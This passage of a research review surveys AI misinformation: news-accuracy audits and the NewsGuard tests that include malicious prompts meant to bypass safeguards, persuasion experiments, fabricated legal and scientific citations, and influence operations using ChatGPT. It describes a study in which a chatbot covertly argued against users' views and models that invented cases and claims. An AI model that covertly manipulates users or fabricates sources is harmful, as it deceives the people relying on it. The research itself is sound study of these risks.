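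In a similar BBC test in December 2024, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of 237 answers in the BBC's part of the 2025 audit. The 14-point drop is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size, but the drop in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The first test used paid or business versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. The questions and some definitions also changed.

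Developers have since replaced the models behind these assistants. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that a study summarised by Bloomberg in May 2026 still found those four assistants unreliable on news. It also cites older tests as evidence that error rates "have not improved", but the tests used different questions and grading, so they can't establish that.

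### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and supplies data for AI safeguards, tests assistants on false claims already spreading online, whereas the EBU chose questions that people ask anyway. According to Euronews (2025), the auditors write three prompts for each of ten claims: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the assistant's safeguards. Each assistant therefore gets 30 prompts. A response can repeat the claim, debunk it or do neither.

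NewsGuard (2025) announced in September that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The results of four rounds suggest a more complicated trend. The denominator in the last column excludes prompts that the chatbots didn't answer.

| Round | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
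| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of prompts with a false reply nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share with a correct debunking rose from 51% to 65%. Both shares could rise because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard blames web search, which gave chatbots recent material to answer from but also exposed them to unreliable sites. Among the answers given, the false share rose by about a third, which is a real deterioration but a smaller one than the title suggests.

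Even this trend is uncertain, because the claims change every round. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports far better results than those for June or August. The chatbots probably didn't improve that much in one month and then get that much worse in the next. With only ten claims per round, two or three difficult ones can change the average substantially.

*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a false claim from June 2025 that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during the war with Israel. Six of 11 chatbots repeated it. *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100 respectively for reliability, had also reported it. The flight-tracking company and the airline both said, to NewsGuard or publicly, that the flight had not taken place. A chatbot that relied only on reputable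 publications could still have given the wrong answer.

Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%, a difference of three false answers versus five out of 30 prompts. Perplexity's decline is harder to dismiss because the chatbot debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

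In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time on average, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This average includes malicious prompts, the kind a propagandist might write. For people who ask sincere questions, the relevant figure is the rate for neutral and leading questions alone.

### Chatbots and search engines

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a test without malicious prompts. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For example, one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR put them to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

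NPR checked whether each answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately in the body, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. Of the 180 chatbot answers, 12 (7%) failed completely, compared with 18 of 120 search pages (15%). The 62 AI summaries above search results also debunked most narratives, but failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed.

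The comparison partly favors search engines, because a page passed if it had one sound link, even if a reader would have clicked on another. But Yandex supplied a quarter of the search pages, so the 15% may not describe Google or Bing. The test covered only 15 narratives, so it is at best weak evidence of a gap between chatbots and search engines.

NPR's 7% is also much lower than NewsGuard's 28% partly because of how the answers were graded. If chatbots debunked three-quarters of the narratives and failed completely on 7%, about 18% of their answers were muddled. For example, Meta AI told a user that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, but the report came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't add until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Counting muddled answers as failures,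 as NPR does elsewhere in its analysis, gives a failure rate of about 25%.

Google objected that many "failed" responses from its products included useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare". The first objection has some merit for people who read to the end and follow the links. Measuring how many do so would require experiments with people.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes large amounts of pro-Kremlin material. The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in a NewsGuard test early that year, and that seven of them cited its articles. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a failure rate of 24%, including non-responses, in a later test, and states that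 the network "was designed to infect the AI models".

The claim that someone seeds assistants' answers has two parts, that the network's operators intend to change the answers and that they succeed. The main alternative explanation is a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that whoever writes about it becomes the leading source. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) asserts that Russian actors have deliberately seeded major datasets, but also warns about data voids. Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist may flood the web on purpose and succeed only on subjects nobody else has written about.

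Citations show that the chatbots' search tools sometimes found Pravda pages, but not that the chatbots repeated claims because of the volume of articles, or that the network's material got into any model's weights. A repeated claim may also have come from elsewhere, because the same stories often circulate on social media and other sites. To test whether volume or a lack of independent coverage explains the repetition, a researcher could compare claims that the network pushes equally hard, some with good independent coverage and some without. Chatbots should repeat both kinds if volume is the cause, but mainly the claims without coverage if the lack of coverage is.

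The nearest evidence comes from Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues. According to Abu-Fadel, the models they tested rejected 93% of narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. This supports the data-void explanation, but fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which probably had more reliable coverage anyway. However, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models about claims it had investigated, both before and after it published its findings.

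Differences between languages also suggest that the available sources matter. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, again counting non-responses as failures. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models were more positive about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the state's control of the media, which would affect models whether or not anyone was trying to influence them.

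In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so the test gave no evidence that the Pravda network has found a special weakness in assistants. On balance, gaps in coverage are the better-supported explanation of when assistants repeat the falsehoods, though some failures have a different cause. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes mistook Russian lookalike sites for the established publications they imitate. The Pravda network's operators may still intend to influence AI models, but error rates can't establish intent.

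### From test questions to ordinary use

Adversarial questions are good for finding weaknesses and for comparing assistants given the same prompts on the same day, but not for estimating an overall error rate. If one question in 1,000 concerned a foreign falsehood of the kind NPR tested, and assistants failed completely on 7% of those, there would be seven such failures per 100,000 questions. Google's point that the questions are rare is fair, but under the same assumptions, assistants answering 100 million questions a day would still leave 7,000 falsehoods uncorrected.

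Tests made up entirely of false claims also can't detect whether an assistant rejects true ones. An assistant that called every claim false would get a perfect score. In the EBU audit, Gemini told Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters that the idea of NASA astronauts being stuck in space was a misconception, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

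Audit questions also become less useful once companies have seen them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google said that some of its responses had already changed. Repeating an audit with the same questions would therefore probably show an improvement even if the products were no better at handling new falsehoods. New questions, like those in NewsGuard's audits, avoid this problem but make trends harder to measure. A random sample of real conversations, like OpenAI's, would be the best basis for estimating the error rate in ordinary use, but outsiders can't normally get one.

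How many people these errors reach depends on how many use assistants for news, which several 2025 surveys collected in the EBU report measured. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries, 7% of people used AI assistants for news every week, including 15% of those under 25. A six-country survey found 6% overall and 8% among people aged 18 to 24. In the United States, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often and another 7% sometimes. Trust was more common than use. In BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

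Surveys about assistants may miss people who read AI-written news without seeking it out. Google's AI summaries appeared for nine in ten of NPR's questions, and Google users can't turn them off.

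## Experiments with readers: how far model-written text persuades

Experiments with readers measure whether people believe what an assistant tells them, which audits don't. Nearly all these experiments test a model that researchers have told to change people's minds, so they are better evidence about deliberate persuasion, including disinformation, than about unintended errors such as a wrong closing time for a polling station.

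### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Each participant then talks with a model that is randomly assigned either to argue for the statement or, in the control group, to chat about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The control group is necessary because ratings can change when people answer the same question twice. Some researchers contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

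If the average final rating is 59 after the persuasive conversation and 50 after the neutral one, the effect is 9 percentage points. One point on this scale is a hundredth of the distance between complete disagreement and complete agreement. An average shift of one point could mean everyone moved slightly, or one person in 50 moved by 50 points. It doesn't mean 1% of people changed sides. Some studies also use "percentage points" for the share of people who support a proposal, which can give a much larger number for the same conversation.

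### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Averaged across versions, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points.

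| Change to the model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, developers' finished models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

More computing power clearly made models more persuasive when the researchers had post-trained them in the same way, but the gain was not clear among developers' finished models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. Post-training can therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in scale.

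The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much a reply would persuade the participant. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest estimate. This method, which a propagandist with a modest budget could also use, raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

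Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could, and better than storytelling or moral appeals. Personalisation added less than a point in every version, even when the model had the participant's age, gender, politics and reasons for their view. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction, whereas in the UK experiments GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The UK result deserves more weight because such a large sample can detect differences of a few points.

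### Why persuasive models were less accurate

The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. A model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample of them.

Accuracy fell when the researchers tried to make the models more persuasive. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all versions.

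When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't show that lies persuade better than truths. A more likely explanation, which they didn't test, is that a model asked for dozens of claims runs out of well-documented facts and moves on to obscure ones, which it is more likely to hallucinate. The trade-off also doesn't always occur. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without changing their persuasiveness.

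### Candidates and voters

In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew the model would try to persuade them. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100.

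The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. For the pro-Trump model, 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* gives a shift of 1.51 points among likely Harris voters, while a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives 2.3 points for conversations about policy. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the US. When the researchers stopped the models from citing facts, the effects fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, models that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

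Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. The co-author puts the US effect at about four times that of political advertising in 2016 and 2020. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran survey experiments with 19,145 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and also found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. These comparisons are per person reached, but an advert can reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

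### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a prize of £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

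Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models were only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits changed length, speed and claims together, so their separate effects are unknown. The format also suited the models, because the human experts had to type to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text. Canvassers might do better on a doorstep.

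The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised an extra 21.3p per person and the canvassers 6.6p, about a third as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the model's lead is far too large to be due to chance. The sums were small, and results might differ for large or regular donations.

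Most of these effects had faded five to ten months later. The models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The models' remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain if participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

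### Conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first, the effect had not faded significantly after two months. The researchers don't explain why it lasted when effects on political opinions faded. Perhaps people rarely hear new arguments about an old conspiracy theory, but often hear them about taxes or immigration.

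Oktar, a critic quoted by Nautilus, argues that information alone shouldn't have a large and lasting effect on beliefs that tie people to their family, religion or political group. The results partly support him. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was about 6 points, which is well below the average but above zero.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations also reduce these beliefs when people think they are talking to a human, so the novelty of talking to an AI doesn't explain the effect. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

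Evidence appears to be essential to debunking. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. Debunking worked when the model announced its aim, when it gave facts without trying to persuade, and when it was brief. It failed only when the researchers told the model to persuade without counterevidence. The success of brief replies suggests that a few facts that address a person's own reasons for a belief can be enough, even though giving more facts helps in political arguments.

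A model's evidence can persuade people even about events too recent to be in its training data. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet.

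The evidence doesn't have to be true, however. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The standard version had similar effects. The study had no control group, but the control conversations in the 2024 experiments had barely changed belief. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

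Debunking had some advantages over promotion. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. In a later experiment with newer models, debunking had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. Promotion's remaining effect came largely from true facts arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker examining one claim at a time would miss.

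The experiments with debaters also suggest that listeners are poor judges of accuracy. How much participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

### From paid participants to the public

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies of AI persuasion require participants to see the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether participants accept it.

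Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both hidden persuasion over eight weeks and a single, openly persuasive conversation. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and voters from three US states used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject arose naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had the openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

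The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations and the covert effect was 0.034, just distinguishable from zero.

The 21 points are a change in the share of people who support the payment, so they aren't comparable with the 9 or 13 points in the UK experiments. On the index, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, which is about the usual size for a laboratory effect. This was ten times as large as the covert effect because people met the argument under different conditions.

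Lack of exposure explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of about five to other causes. Forty per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard the argument because of the instructions, which is a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

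One of those causes is probably that passing remarks are weak. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Another cause of the tenfold difference is decay, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert remarks were weeks old. If the open effect had faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 UK experiments, where about 40% remained after a month, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.14.

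People can also switch to another source. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the others during the experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that people who had reason to think a model was biased considered it less persuasive and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to have its chatbot argue more often or more openly, and would risk losing users.

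Users rarely ask about politics, though doing so might give a model an opening to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

Their experiment may overstate everyday effects because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm view. It may also understate them because the researchers kept the hidden instructions mild and didn't train the model to persuade, as a determined company could. The experiment is strong evidence that laboratory results exaggerate what a discreet chatbot can do, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that people consult because they want political advice.

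The effect of competing messages is the least certain. Most experiments give each participant one side of an argument, whereas a voter in an election hears several. The best evidence comes from the experiments in which a model promoted conspiracy theories. GPT-4o without safeguards first raised participants' belief. A second conversation then rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But those participants got the correction immediately, and someone misled in ordinary life may never see one.

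## Records of false text in circulation

Court records are one of the few places where a model's false text regularly comes to light after someone has relied on it, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up cited cases and can discover that they don't exist. OpenAI also publishes reports on covert propaganda campaigns whose accounts it has banned. Both sources document real use, but they include only what someone detected.

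### Invented cases in court

The main record of fabricated citations is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and lecturer, started in April 2025. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation of a nonexistent case. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, except in a few cases that Charlotin describes as a judgment call. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A fabricated citation therefore gets into the database only if someone notices it, the court discusses it in writing and Charlotin learns of the decision.

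The total number of recorded cases rose from 486 in October 2025 to 2,334 in November 2026. About two-thirds of the cases are American (1,492 of 2,184 in mid-October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill). US court documents are easier to obtain, so this share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

Most of the people responsible are not lawyers. Of the 324 US cases in the database when Cronkite News (2025) examined it, 189 involved people representing themselves, 128 involved lawyers and two involved judges. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the numbers of lawyers and self-represented litigants were both growing steadily.

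The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. The reply cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations. After Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

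In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". The lawyers could probably have avoided much of this by admitting the error when Avianca first raised it.

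Later penalties for lawyers have often been similar in size. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports sanctions of $3,000 in Delaware against two of the three lawyers on a brief. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a heavier penalty in Massachusetts, where a federal judge barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after fictitious citations appeared in three filings. Self-represented litigants often get only a warning, as two did in US decisions of 30 October 2025 that Charlotin lists, but a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and imposed costs.

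Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite fabricated cases still win because they were right on the merits (Citizen Digital, *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*). Even then, the other side has to spend time and money looking for decisions that don't exist. Models invent facts as well as law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony that a lawyer then used in the appeal.

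### Is the problem growing?

Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth-quarter count stood at 117 when Robert's article appeared in late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database had only 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, over 200 earlier decisions reached the database late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

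Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising it with AI and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. A program that checks only whether a case exists would not detect these errors.

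Estimating the share of filings with invented citations requires checking filings nobody complained about, so a count of decisions isn't enough. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park checked millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they found that about 6% of citations were defective in every year, with no spike after generative AI arrived.

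This tempers the headlines, but it doesn't show that invented cases are rare. Suppose a million citations include 60,000 defective ones, most of them typing errors that still let a reader find the case. If AI added 3,000 fabrications, the rate would rise only from 6% to 6.3%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. The fabrications might do more damage than the typing errors, since a reader can't find the source. Sobel, Liu and Park stress that hallucinations are hard to tell from human errors at this scale.

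### Invented references in research

Scientific papers are easier to audit because large indexes cover most of the works they cite. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles.

The researchers searched two large indexes for each cited title, cleaned up the entries that had no match, and looked for the remainder in Google Scholar. Some references still had no match, but this happened even before ChatGPT because of formatting errors and obscure sources. They therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. This method gives an estimate for each of the four collections but does not identify which references a model invented.

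The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses references that combine a real title with false details and allows small differences in wording.

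The excess of invented references was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers that showed more of those signs. This suggests that language models were the cause, although in principle there could be another, such as a general decline in care. Many papers contained one or two invented references and few contained mostly invented ones, as would happen if authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking them up.

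Checks before publication caught only a minority of nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically audit reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Journal reviewers have less reason than opposing lawyers to look up every source.

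Hale (2026) reported in June, in *A major KPMG report on AI*, that a publication about AI by the consultancy KPMG was full of AI hallucinations.

### Covert campaigns

To trace deliberate campaigns, OpenAI can read the prompts of accounts it suspects and search the internet for the resulting text. It rates each campaign from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. A campaign rated 1 stays on one platform without spreading. One rated 3 reaches several communities on several platforms, and one rated 4 gets into mainstream media.

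The 2026 ratings cover most of the scale. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rates two campaigns at 1. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) rates one at a low 3, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) rates one at a high 3 and two at a low 4. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the first rating of 5 came in October.

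| Operation and likely origin | Use of ChatGPT | Output and response | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs (China) | Short comments, cartoons, work reports | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Fish Food (Russia) | Translation, batches of comments, planning | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
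| No Bell (Russia) | Long articles and posts about Africa | 53 articles under one apparently invented byline; little response on social media | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | At least seven invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; few comments | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Fake leaked documents, staff management | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The scale measures what kind of outlet a message gets into, so an article on a news site counts even if nobody reads it. A higher rating therefore doesn't mean a larger audience. No Bell got a 4 because African news sites published its articles, although its most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. Fish Food got a 3, but one of its posts had over 150,000 views.

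Fish Food served Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In one case a user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular post came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular, with 57 views, came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that an account's follower count mattered more than whether AI had written the text. That is plausible, but the sample is only six posts, their wording differed, and there were no human-written posts to compare them with.

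Dark Clark used AI for a small part of its work. The scheme was built around Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran a Latin American research centre. Real people in the region worked for the centre, apparently without knowing that Russians controlled it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees, not a model, produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and to discuss wages, hiring and firing.

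They also spread fake audio during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, releasing a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Johnson attributes the high rating to such denials and fact-checks, since officials tend to respond only once a story has spread widely.

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) covers the five operations OpenAI reported on in May 2024, none of which it rated above 2. Ratings have risen since then. Better models may have helped, but the operators' other methods matter too. Dark Clark hired people, and the International Burke Institute mostly copied articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name.

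### Sites that look like news

Several campaigns ran pages that posed as local news outlets. Operation Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, used six Facebook pages created within two days in October 2025. The pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got single-digit engagement. Regional news sites in Argentina also ran some of the campaign's articles, which was enough for a rating of low 4.

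Videos drew more views but not much more reaction. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos from an operation called Stop News, which used an AI newsreader. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them.

Outsiders have trouble counting AI-written articles because operators try to hide that AI wrote them. The user behind No Bell sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian news site published one of the articles with its dashes removed, which garbled the sentences.

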